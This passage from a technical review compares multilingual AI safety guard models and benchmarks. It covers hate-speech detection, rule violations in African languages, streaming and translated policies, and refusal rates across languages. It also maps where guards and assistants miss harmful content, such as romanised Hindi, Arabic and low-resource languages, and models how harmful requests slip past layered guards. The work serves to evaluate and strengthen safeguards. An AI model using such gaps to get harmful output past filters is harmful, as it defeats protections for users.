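The training data are much narrower than the list. Zhao and colleagues used 1.19 million examples, almost half of them in Chinese or English. Their breakdown names 13 languages and groups the rest at 5.64%, or about 67,000 examples. They translated material into 15 additional languages, most of which are probably among the 13. That leaves around 100 languages and dialects on the list with few safety examples or none. For these, the guard has to rely on cross-lingual transfer, applying what it learned about harm in Chinese or English to a language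 that the underlying Qwen3 model can process. Zhao and colleagues credit the Qwen3 base for performance in languages with little training coverage, but they publish no separate prompt score for Bengali or Swahili, so readers can't check how well transfer works in either.

### Hate speech without hateful words

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems: the word list and the toxicity classifier described earlier, Qwen3Guard at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard. The test cases came from HateCheck, an English test suite for hate-speech detection, and its successor in ten other languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the cases, which avoids the main weakness of machine-translated tests.

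They chose cases in which vocabulary is a poor guide to harm. The harmful ones, 138 to 145 per language, express hatred of a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones resemble hate speech on the surface. Some quote a hateful remark to condemn it, while others mention a minority neutrally or use a swear word for emphasis. The three guards classified at least 418 harmless cases in each language, and each case was presented as a user's message to an assistant. For Qwen3Guard, only "unsafe" counted as a flag, which corresponds to loose mode.

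| Language | Measure | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hate missed | 15.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| | Harmless flagged | 41.3% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| | AUC | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Eight other languages | Hate missed | 19.3–42.1% | 9.3–24.3% | 1.4–5.7% |
| | Harmless flagged | 40.0–49.9% | 23.0–31.1% | 58.9–65.4% |
| | AUC | 0.59–0.68 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.77–0.85 |
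| Arabic | Hate missed | 49.7% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| | Harmless flagged | 43.4% | 28.7% | 69.0% |
| | AUC | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | Hate missed | 72.1% | 77.1% | 40.0% |
| | Harmless flagged | 22.7% | 19.9% | 56.7% |
| | AUC | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

PolyGuard missed the least hate in every language, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless cases in each one. In English, it missed only 0.7% of hateful text but flagged 60.7% of harmless text.

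In romanised Hindi, PolyGuard flagged 60.0% of the hateful cases and 56.7% of the harmless ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart. The 8B Qwen3Guard model had the same problem, though it flagged far less: 22.9% of the hateful cases and 19.9% of the harmless ones. Lowering its cut-off would increase flags on hateful and harmless text at nearly the same rate. This is why both guards have an AUC of 0.54.

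The larger models were clearly better in most languages. Over English and the eight languages grouped in the table, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the 8B model and PolyGuard. But AUC stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi and rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, so an operator who upgraded because of the higher average would have done little for Arabic speakers. The larger models also had a wider AUC gap between their best and worst languages: 0.33 for PolyGuard and 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard, compared with 0.20 for the smaller one. The 8B model even missed more Arabic hate than the small one, 63.4% compared with 49.7%, because it flagged less Arabic text, hateful or not.

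People can judge many of these cases correctly. The native speakers who validated the test suites scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless ones passed. Across all five systems, 51 of the 55 system-language pairs scored reliably below the annotators. Three of the four exceptions were the guards in French, which matched the annotators mainly because the annotators did badly, labelling 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch.

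Script is the most obvious possible reason for the guards' poor results in Hindi. PolyGuard's Hindi training data was probably in Devanagari, the script its translation model produces, but the test cases are in Latin letters, which many people use to type Hindi online. Poor training translations are a less likely cause, since human raters gave PolyGuard's Hindi the highest translation score of all 16 languages. Sabadin and colleagues did not run the same cases in Devanagari, so the script explanation is untested. They point out that the toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the hate in romanised Hindi, which suggests that some systems can process the text. But the classifier also flagged 57.7% of the harmless Hindi cases, and its AUC of 0.64 is only somewhat better than the guards' 0.54.

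Script can't explain the poor results in Arabic, because the same guards did well on Arabic in Zhao and colleagues' test, with F1 scores of 88.4 for the 8B Qwen3Guard model in strict mode and 84.9 for PolyGuard. A plausible explanation is that much of the toxic text in RTP-LX contains words that mark it as toxic. A guard that had learned Arabic insults, but couldn't understand how they were used in a sentence, would do well on such text and badly on the hate-speech cases. The mode also explains part of the difference for Qwen3Guard. Strict mode would have caught more hate, but the small model flagged 78% to 85% of harmless cases in ten languages and 68% in Hindi when Sabadin and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag.

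Detecting hate speech is also outside the guards' intended task, which is to judge requests to an assistant under a broad safety policy. A person who types a hateful remark may not be requesting anything. This mismatch probably makes the absolute error rates look worse than they would on ordinary prompts, though both guards' policies do cover hate. It is a less convincing explanation for the differences between languages, because the task was just as unusual in English, where the larger guards had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87.

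The results give little direct evidence about low-resource languages, because the paper counts none of the eleven it tests as low-resource. The authors therefore expect the test to understate the problem. That seems likely, but it is an extrapolation, and Arabic and Hindi were hard here for reasons that may have nothing to do with scarce web text. The suites also use the same types of case in each language rather than translations of the same sentences, so some of the difference between languages may come from how the cases were written.

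The authors have a commercial interest in the result. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding co-founded it and Kingston advises it. Their paper argues that moderation should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains. Tuteliq develops this approach among others, and evidence that existing systems fail to judge messages this way supports the paper's argument. The authors disclose these interests, tested no Tuteliq product, and released their code and the output for every case, so others can check the figures.

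### How large a gap chance alone produces

In the simulation by Sabadin and colleagues described earlier, ten languages had 100 cases each and the same 10% error rate, but the best and worst results still differed by an average of 9.2 points.

The size of this gap follows from ordinary sampling error. With a true error rate p and n cases, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 points.

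A single language will therefore usually land within a few points of 10%. But the headline gap is between the highest and lowest of ten languages. For ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.08 standard errors apart. With a standard error of 3 points, chance alone would therefore produce an average gap of about 9.2 points.

The expected gap grows with the number of languages. With 20 languages of 100 cases each, it is 11.1 points, so a developer who tests more languages will tend to report a larger disparity even if the guard has the same true error rate in every language. Larger test sets reduce the gap slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. At 800 cases per language, the expected gap for ten languages is still 3.3 points. A tester needs about 200 cases per language for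 an 80% chance of detecting that one language has an error rate 10 points worse than the others, and about 800 for a 5-point difference.

The usual way to put an interval around the gap between the highest and lowest rates is a bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data. These intervals often miss the true gap. When the true gap was zero, the interval never included zero, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

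Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times and recording the gap after each shuffle, to see how large a gap to expect if language made no difference. They shuffled whole templates because cases generated from the same sentence pattern tend to succeed or fail together. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which raised the gap expected by chance to about 1.7 times what it would be if the cases were independent.

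The main finding easily passes this test. The 8B Qwen3Guard model's miss rates in English and romanised Hindi differ by 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Without Hindi, the largest gap is 54.9 points, between English and Arabic, compared with 20.1 expected. PolyGuard's largest gap is 39.3 points with Hindi, compared with 12.7 expected, and 15.1 points without it, compared with 8.4 expected.

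The results support only half of Sabadin and colleagues' claim that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic. PolyGuard did miss more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. It also flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in any other language, but its false-positive rates across the eleven languages span only 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a span of 12.6. By the paper's own test, Arabic's higher rate could therefore be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that PolyGuard over-flagged in every language and missed more hate in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

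### Supported languages and measured detection

A developer who lists a language as supported may mean that the underlying model was trained on text in it, that the safety training data included it, or that somebody tested the guard in it. For most of Qwen3Guard's 119 languages and dialects, the published evidence supports little more than the first meaning. The evidence for PolyGuard's list is stronger, because its developers trained and tested the guard in all 17 languages. However, PolyGuard could not separate hateful from harmless text in Hindi as many people type it.

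A language's absence from a guard model's training data does not always lead to poor detection. PolyGuard's languages do not include Indonesian, while Indonesian makes up 5.38% of Qwen3Guard's training data, or about 64,000 examples. On the Indonesian prompts in RTP-LX, PolyGuard scored 74.6, and the 8B Qwen3Guard model in strict mode scored 75.3. Cross-lingual transfer apparently made up for most of PolyGuard's lack of direct training in Indonesian. The same may not hold for a language that the base model understands poorly.

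An operator therefore needs both false-positive and miss rates for the specific language, script and kind of harm. All three guards flagged both harmful and harmless text less often in romanised Hindi, so false-positive rates alone would have made Hindi speakers seem the best treated.

Guards released in 2026 have not removed the gap. In August 2026, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced a 3-billion-parameter guard. The operator writes a policy as a yes-or-no question, and the guard returns a score for how likely the answer is to be yes. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues trained it on about 54 million examples and compared it with nine other guards (*Shieldstral*, 2026). The table shows F1 on prompts for Shieldstral and four of the others, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 (2026) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard (2025).

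| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 91.4 | 77.9 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| PolyGuard | 90.1 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 88.7 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 83.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 87.7 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (average of both modes) | 85.6 | 74.6 | 65.1 | 68.0 |

Shieldstral has the best English score of the five, but its score drops by almost 23 points in the "other languages" column, where Nemotron 3.5's drops by 5. Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard have the same overall F1 of 84.9 across all of the text benchmarks, which include assistants' answers, even though they differ by nearly 14 points on prompts in those languages. Calvi and colleagues acknowledge that Shieldstral underperforms on prompts in Arabic, Indonesian and "other low-resource languages".

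The Indonesian column probably overstates the drop. The scores combine RTP-LX with PolyGuard's benchmark, which has no Indonesian, so the Indonesian prompts come from RTP-LX alone while the English ones come from both. The "other languages" column pools every language not listed separately, including German, Dutch and Swedish, which are not low-resource by any of the usual definitions. Good results in those languages could mask very poor ones in a language such as Swahili.

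## UbuntuGuard: judging answers in Zulu and nine other African languages

Nearly all the tests described so far used prompts. Output guards, which judge an assistant's answers, may have to judge text in a low-resource language even when the prompt is in English. For example, a nurse might ask an assistant in English for a leaflet in Zulu. The input guard checks only the English request, in the language it usually handles best, and lets it through because it looks ordinary. Only the output guard checks the Zulu text, so it has to catch anything harmful before the nurse sees it.

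No published study seems to measure how many more harmful answers a guard misses when the prompt stays in English and only the language of the answer changes. The closest evidence comes from *UbuntuGuard*, a benchmark published in January 2026. It tests whether models can tell that an AI agent has broken a set of rules during a conversation in an African language. The user and the agent always speak the same language, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of changing only the answer's language.

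### Length, mixed languages and streaming

Answers are usually longer than prompts and may contain one harmful sentence among many harmless ones. Their length also makes training data harder to translate accurately. *PolyGuard* reports the results of using GPT-4o to grade machine translations. In French, GPT-4o rated 87% of prompts as entirely correct but only 28% of answers. Most of the other answers had small errors, which are more likely in any long text, and only 5% were bad translations, compared with 3% of prompts. It is unclear how much these errors matter, because removing low-quality translations from the training data improved one version of PolyGuard on most tests but made another worse.

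An output guard usually reads the prompt along with the answer. An English prompt could help the guard work out what a Zulu answer is about, or it could make a harmful answer look innocent. Some English may help, since it seemed to help MD-Judge on mixed-language prompts, and PolyGuard's F1 on the Aegis prompts was about 2 points higher when they mixed languages than when they were fully translated. But the English words in those mixed prompts probably carried some of the harmful meaning, whereas the English in an ordinary request followed by a harmful Zulu answer would carry none of it.

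The guard also has to distinguish the user's words from the assistant's. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai experiment that combined projects by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, found that GPT-5-nano sometimes failed to do this in Farsi. In one test, an asylum seeker asked about having to unlock a phone for the Croatian authorities and mentioned thinking about buying a new phone and opening new accounts. GPT-5-nano, acting as the guard, rejected the assistant's answer for describing ways to evade the law, which the experimenters cite as a case of confusing the prompt with the answer.

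Many assistants display an answer as they write it, so a guard that checks only the finished answer may act after the user has read the harmful part. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token (a word or part of a word) as it appears, which means it judges the early parts of an answer before the rest is written. It flags the answer once it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial.

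The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares both methods on the answers in PolyGuard's benchmark. These are the F1 scores in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. The other languages are Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai.

| Model size | English, whole answer | English, streaming | Eight other languages, whole answer | Eight other languages, streaming |
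|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 75.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 | 68.8 |
| 4 billion | 79.3 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 74.6 |
| 8 billion | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 74.3 |

With streaming, the smallest model loses 4 points in these languages and none in English. The larger models lose about as much in English as elsewhere. None of the eight languages is low-resource by the usual definitions. The Qwen team warns that streaming may cause more false alarms and missed harm in low-resource languages, but publishes no measurement for them.

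### How UbuntuGuard works

UbuntuGuard starts from questions that an AI system might handle badly, written for Google's Amplify Initiative by 155 experts in six African countries. The experts included doctors, teachers, lawyers, bankers and religious leaders. The benchmark uses a subset of the English questions. For each one, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in the relevant country. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one in which the agent follows every rule and one in which it breaks at least one, sometimes subtly.

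One question comes from a young Nigerian who has heard that pastors are rich and wonders whether to become one. The rules forbid the agent to present the work as a path to quick wealth. In the conversation that breaks them, the agent gives mostly sensible advice but adds that starting a ministry "can be a lucrative venture if done correctly". The usual harm categories, such as violence or hate, give a guard little reason to flag that. The benchmark therefore tests both whether a guard understands the language and whether it can apply unfamiliar rules.

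The developers used Google Translate to put the rules and conversations into 11 African languages, and an automatic judge scored the translations. Four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, reviewed 20 examples in their language. Based on their judgments, the developers kept an example only if both the rules and the conversation scored above 70%. They dropped Tumbuka, a language spoken in Malawi, because it scored close to zero. That left 2,307 test items in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu.

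This check is weakest for the six languages without a native-speaking validator, which include Zulu and Ewe. All 345 Ewe examples passed the cut-off, but only 98 of 388 did in Igbo. Google Translate may be that much better at Ewe, but the automatic judge may also miss errors in a language it handles poorly. The developers write that they removed languages whose average score was below the cut-off, but six of the ten they kept averaged below 70% for the translated rules. Igbo averaged only 42.6%, though the cut-off does seem to have worked on individual examples.

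### Scores in three settings

The developers tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models in three settings. In the first, the rules and the conversation are both in English. In the second, the conversation is in an African language but the rules stay in English. In the third, both are in the African language.

DynaGuard and the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can apply rules that an operator writes. The other five guards learned fixed categories of harm. They include NVIDIA's CultureGuard, trained on nine languages (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025, *CultureGuard*), and NVIDIA's older NeMoGuard, trained on the English Aegis 2.0 data. The table shows F1 for all eight.

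| Guard | All English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| DynaGuard | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| CultureGuard | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| PolyGuard | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
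| NeMoGuard | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |

The developers created one compliant and one violating conversation for each question, so about half of the test items should be violations. A guard that flagged everything would score about 67. When everything is in the African language, only DynaGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard clearly beat that score. CultureGuard equals it, and the other five score lower.

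NeMoGuard's score of 1.41 means it caught fewer than one violation in a hundred. Llama Guard 3 probably caught no more than 30%, and the 120B gpt-oss-safeguard no more than 54%. These limits assume that half the conversations were violations and that each guard flagged violations at least as often as compliant conversations. Llama Guard 3 and NeMoGuard already did badly in English, where the main difficulty was the unfamiliar rules. gpt-oss-safeguard scored nearly perfectly in English, so its lower scores in the African languages are better evidence of a language problem.

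PolyGuard is the only one of the 15 models that scored lowest in English. UbuntuGuard describes this as comparatively better robustness and reports that PolyGuard missed more violations in English than in the other settings. PolyGuard may simply have flagged African-language text more readily, as Aegis-Defensive probably did with other languages on XSafety. That could raise PolyGuard's F1 from 58 towards 67.

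If the developers' account of its errors is right, CultureGuard clearly over-flagged. They say that it, too, missed the largest share of violations in English. Its English F1 of 86.76 means it caught at least 77% of violations there, so it must have caught at least that share in the African languages. Its F1 in those languages was only 67.00, so it must also have flagged at least half of the compliant conversations, and as an output guard it would block a lot of good advice.

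The English test has 2,449 items and does not match the African-language test item for item, so some of the difference in scores may come from the questions. But different questions are unlikely to explain a drop of 19 points for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, or 43 for the larger one.

### Zulu, Swahili, Ewe and Nyanja

The developers also give error rates for some languages, combining missed violations and false alarms across several models. With everything in the African language, the models got 32% of Zulu items wrong, 24% of Swahili items and 44% of Nyanja items. With English rules, they got 19% of Swahili items and 41% of Ewe items wrong. A model that always gave the same verdict would be wrong about half the time, so the models did not do much better than that in Ewe and Nyanja.

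The Nyanja figure is much less certain than the others because only 39 items passed the translation check. For a single guard, an error rate of 44% on 39 items has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Averaging over several guards only partly reduces this uncertainty, since they all judge the same 39 conversations. Zulu has 318 items and Swahili has 435, so the 8-point difference between them is more likely to be real.

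Ewe's error rate is harder to interpret. The developers attribute it to a lack of Ewe in the underlying models. That is plausible, but no native speaker checked the Ewe translations, and errors in them would also make the guards look worse. The article is also inconsistent. It calls Ewe the most difficult language in every setting, but gives Nyanja and Luganda, at 44% and 42%, as the worst when everything is in the African language.

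### Model size and safety tuning

The developers suggest that a larger model has a "multilingual safety buffer", because it has learned more about many languages from its larger training set. Their general-purpose models allow a rough test within families:

| Model family and sizes | English rules, African-language conversation | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B and 70B | 77.32 → 87.62 | 69.68 → 76.50 |
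| Qwen, 8B and 32B | 68.72 → 80.87 | 71.75 → 73.31 |
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 81.36 → 80.25 | 75.36 → 64.61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B and 120B | 84.85 → 81.48 | 78.27 → 51.96 |

A larger model can do better, but an operator can't rely on size. Size helped Llama and Qwen, especially with English rules, but it did not help either version of gpt-oss. Both versions got much worse when the rules were also in the African language. DeepSeek-3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had the best score in that setting, 80.59. The 20B gpt-oss-safeguard was only 2.3 points behind with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

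The developers suggest that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard did poorly because safety tuning made the 120B model so specialised in English safety patterns that it lost some of its flexibility in other languages. The evidence is that it scored 51.96 with everything in the African language, while the untuned gpt-oss of the same size scored 64.61. But when only the rules were in English, the tuned model was slightly ahead, with 81.48 compared with 80.25. If tuning had damaged its grasp of African languages in general, it should have done worse there too.

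The untuned gpt-oss also scored almost 11 points lower at 120B than at 20B, so tuning can't be the whole explanation. The larger model seems to have trouble with rules written in African languages, and tuning seems to make this worse. It may have failed more often to produce a usable verdict, which would lower F1 even if it understood the conversation. The developers did not test this or any other cause.

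The table contradicts the text in other places too. The text gives Qwen's 8B model an English score of 98.56, but the table lists that score for the 32B model and 98.04 for the 8B. The text also says that large general-purpose models consistently beat guards that read an operator's rules. In the table, the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard outscores every general-purpose model except Llama 70B when only the conversation is in an African language, and every one except DeepSeek when both the conversation and the rules are.

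### Translating the rules

An operator serving Zulu speakers must choose whether to give the guard its rules in English or Zulu. UbuntuGuard's two African-language settings help with this choice because they use the same conversations and change only the language of the rules. Eleven of the 15 models did better with English rules. The advantage was 6.6 points for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 29.5 points for the larger one.

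The translated rules worked better for the other four, and Qwen3Guard gained the most, 11.5 points. The paper says that scores with English rules "generally fall between" those in the other two settings, but there are some large exceptions. Verdicts changed with the language of the rules even for the guards with fixed categories of harm, so the developers probably included the rules in those guards' prompts too.

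Poor translation may account for some of the losses. The automatic judge usually gave the translated rules lower scores than the conversations. In Yoruba, for example, the rules averaged 54.3% and the conversations 92.4% before the developers removed the worst examples. Rules that a Yoruba speaker wrote from scratch might have worked better, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

In the Mozilla.ai experiment, three assistants each answered the same 30 questions from asylum seekers and officials in both English and Farsi. Three guards then judged every answer twice, once against an English version of a policy and once against a Farsi version. The policy covered accuracy, practicality and respect as well as safety. Since the two versions mean the same thing, an ideal guard would give the same verdict both times.

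The guard Glider changed its score by at least 2 points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which assistant had written the answer. GPT-5-nano, which gave only yes-or-no verdicts, reversed 10% to 21% of them on average over three runs. FlowJudge changed its score by 2 points or more in at most 3.3% of cases. The experimenters caution that FlowJudge's stability may only reflect leniency. Its average scores were all above 4 out of 5, leaving little room for change. The experimenters ran Glider only once, so some of its changes may be random.

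The Farsi policy usually made Glider stricter, with lower average scores in five of six comparisons. But it made GPT-5-nano more lenient on one assistant's English answers, of which GPT-5-nano rejected 11 of 30 with the English policy and only 3 with the Farsi policy. A Farsi-speaking researcher on the team accepted all 30. Translating a policy can therefore make a guard more or less strict, so an operator would have to test the exact combination of guard, policy and language. Farsi has much more web text than any of UbuntuGuard's ten languages, so verdicts in Ewe or Luganda may well be less stable.

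### Answers in better-resourced languages

Joshi and colleagues found no general tendency for guards to lose more performance outside English on answers than on prompts, although Llama Guard 3 did lose more recall on answers in Meta's own tests. They tested guards on prompts and answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The table gives F1 in English and the average over the other eight languages. Llama Guard 4 is a newer guard from Meta.

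| Guard | Prompts, English | Prompts, other eight | Answers, English | Answers, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | 86.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| PolyGuard | 86.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| NeMoGuard | 86.3 | 61.1 | 87.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.4 | 71.1 | 64.3 | 60.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 71.6 | 66.9 | 64.2 | 57.0 |

NeMoGuard lost 25 points on prompts but only 9 on answers. Every other guard in the table except Llama Guard 4 also lost less on answers, possibly because a harmful answer often describes the harm at length, which gives a guard more to recognise than a short request does. The comparison is rough because F1 depends on the share of harmful items, which may differ between the prompts and the answers. CultureGuard also has an advantage because Joshi and colleagues made its training data and this test set with the same method.

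PolyGuard's developers reported an average F1 across 17 languages of 74.1 on answers and 87.1 on prompts. Language doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, because judging answers was already harder for PolyGuard in English. When the Qwen team tested it on the same benchmark, it scored 77.7 on English answers and 74.9 on answers in the eight languages listed earlier for the streaming test.

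Qwen3Guard's scores varied even less across languages. In loose mode, its 8B model scored between 76.6 and 78.9 on answers in every language group, and strict mode made almost no difference. On RTP-LX's toxic prompts outside English, by contrast, the same model had scored 31 points lower in loose mode than in strict mode. The Qwen team suggests that answers may be easier to label consistently because datasets disagree less about them than about whether a borderline prompt is unsafe when the assistant might still answer it safely.

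A guard that does almost as well in one group of languages as in English can do much worse in another. CultureGuard's F1 on answers was only 1 point lower in Joshi and colleagues' eight other languages than in English, but on UbuntuGuard it scored 17 to 20 points lower in the African languages than in English. Qwen3Guard's gap was about 2 points on PolyGuard's benchmark and 22 to 33 points on UbuntuGuard. UbuntuGuard's unfamiliar rules can't fully explain the larger gaps, because the guards had to apply the same kind of rules in English.

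### Translated text and an assistant's own Zulu

UbuntuGuard may also be easier than real use in one respect, because its conversations began as fluent English and their translations had to pass a check. A deployed output guard must judge text that an assistant writes directly in Zulu or Ewe, which may be clumsy or partly meaningless.

*AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals and guards in African languages, found that assistants' answers were generally safe and well written in English, but more often both unsafe and badly written in African languages. According to the study, a garbled answer can look like a failure to help, which would make an assistant seem safer than it is. The same problem affects tests of output guards, because someone has to decide whether a barely intelligible answer to a harmful request counts as harmful.

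*AfriGuard* also trained a small guard, with 270 million parameters, on English and African-language data, but it still performed better in English. To measure the risk in a case like the nurse's leaflet, researchers would need answers that assistants had written themselves in response to English prompts, and native speakers to judge whether each answer makes sense and whether it is harmful.

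## From a missed prompt to a harmful answer

A harmful prompt that gets past an input guard does no damage unless the assistant and the output guard fail too. In a product with both guards, the chance that a harmful request ends in a harmful answer is roughly:

input guard's miss rate × chance that the assistant gives a usable harmful answer × output guard's miss rate

Whether the answer is usable matters because an assistant can comply with a request in a language it handles badly and still produce nothing that would help anyone do harm.

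### Multiplying three failure rates

Take a hypothetical product with these failure rates:

| Language | Input guard misses | Assistant gives a usable harmful answer | Output guard misses | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Low-resource language | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.032 |

Each layer is four times as likely to fail in the low-resource language, so the product of their failure rates is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as large. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 50 would end in a harmful answer in English and 3,200 in the other language. A guard miss rate of 0.4 is within the range found in Yang and colleagues' study, where the four guards missed roughly 28% to 77% of MultiJail's translated prompts.

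Multiplying the three rates gives the correct result if the second rate covers only prompts that the input guard missed, and the third covers only harmful answers to those prompts. But researchers usually test each layer separately, on a full set of items. Multiplying those rates assumes that the layers fail independently, and the result can be very different if they don't.

Suppose half of the requests in the low-resource language use words that all three systems handle well, with the same failure rates as in English. The other half use words that none of the systems handles well, with failure rates of 0.7, 0.35 and 0.7. The averages are still 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but the chance that all three layers fail is the average of 0.0005 and 0.1715, or 0.086, nearly three times the independent estimate. If the failures overlap as much as the averages allow, the chance is 0.2, which is the assistant's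 own failure rate, so the guards would add no protection.

The failures of the input guard, the chat model and the output guard are likely to overlap somewhat when a language was scarce in the training text of all three. An operator who uses one model as both guards, as Llama Guard's design allows, should expect more overlap.

Linked failures can also make harm less likely. Suppose a quarter of the requests are so garbled that the input guard passes all of them and the assistant never gives a usable answer. To keep the averages the same, the guard must miss 20% of the remaining requests and the assistant must give harmful answers to about 27% of them. With the same output guard, the chance of harm is 0.016, half the independent estimate. Whether the independent estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on whether the assistant understands the requests that the guard missed.

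### A statistical model of refusals

The most detailed study of the assistant's part in this calculation is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, from May 2026. It measures refusals by assistants and gives no miss rate for any guard, despite the word "guardrails" in its title. The Stanford University researchers ran MultiJail's 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages on each of 61 model configurations, producing 1.9 million responses. The configurations came from 16 commercial models, each run at up to four settings for output randomness.

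GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1, for step-by-step help with the harm, to 5, for a clear refusal. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. A score of 3, for a refusal that leaked some useful detail, counted as unsafe, so the unsafe rates include some answers that gave little help.

A bare unsafe rate does not show whether the model, the prompt or the language caused the failure. To separate these causes, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as a correct one:

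P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general robustness
- δ, how much more or less robust that model is in the given language
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, the difficulty that the language adds across all models and prompts
- τ, any further difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language
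- α, how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For a hypothetical model with θ = 2 and a prompt with β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.3, γ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5 in another language, the total falls to 1 and the chance of a safe answer falls to 73%. Half of the drop in the total comes from τ, a problem with this prompt in this language that a tester could fix or remove. The unsafe rate alone would show only a rise from 12% to 27%.

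γ and τ are hard to tell apart. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the cause could be the language (γ) or 315 separate prompt problems (τ), and the equation fits equally well either way. The researchers therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small and a few are large. Their method of picking the 40 prompts is imperfect. When they tested it on simulated data in which half of the prompts had a language gap, with gaps resembling those in the real data, 27% of the prompts it picked had one, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

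Most of the variation in τ came from individual prompts, with language and type of harm together explaining only 8.2%. Large gaps were more common for physical crimes such as theft than for discrimination, and in the languages with the least web text. A phrase that loses its criminal sense in translation could get past both a guard and an assistant, which would undermine the independence assumption. Testing this would require running guards on the same prompts.

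The predictive model performed well for a language missing from its training data, with an AUC of 0.875. For a developer whose models were missing from that data, a plain table of average results by prompt and language performed better, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with 0.834 for the predictive model. An operator considering a new developer's assistant could therefore use the table with no loss in predictive performance.

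### Assistants that failed most often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe rate in English, the opposite of what the 2023 refusal studies would predict. These 22 consisted of all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five configurations of Anthropic's Claude.

The count exaggerates how widespread the reversal is, because a model tested at four settings counts four times. With one setting per model, the reversal appears in 6 of 16 models. If language made no difference, English would be the worst of the ten languages in about one model in ten, or one or two of the 16. Six is clearly more than that, but four of the six are versions of Grok. The reversal in Grok is large, with an unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and between 12.3% and 15.4% in the three low-resource languages. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which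 leaves much less room for a gap between languages.

The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, and again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. The group had changed, with eight fewer Grok configurations and eight of OpenAI's GPT configurations that had not shown the reversal before. So the reversal is not limited to MultiJail, but a model may show it on one set of prompts and not on another.

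Incomprehension does not seem to explain the gap between English and the low-resource languages. In an audit of Grok's answers, another model labeled about 2% of the low-resource-language prompts as misunderstood. English was still 6 to 10 points worse after correction for these cases. However, the audit counted any answer that engaged with the content as genuine, so it could have missed cases where Grok answered a different request from the one in the prompt.

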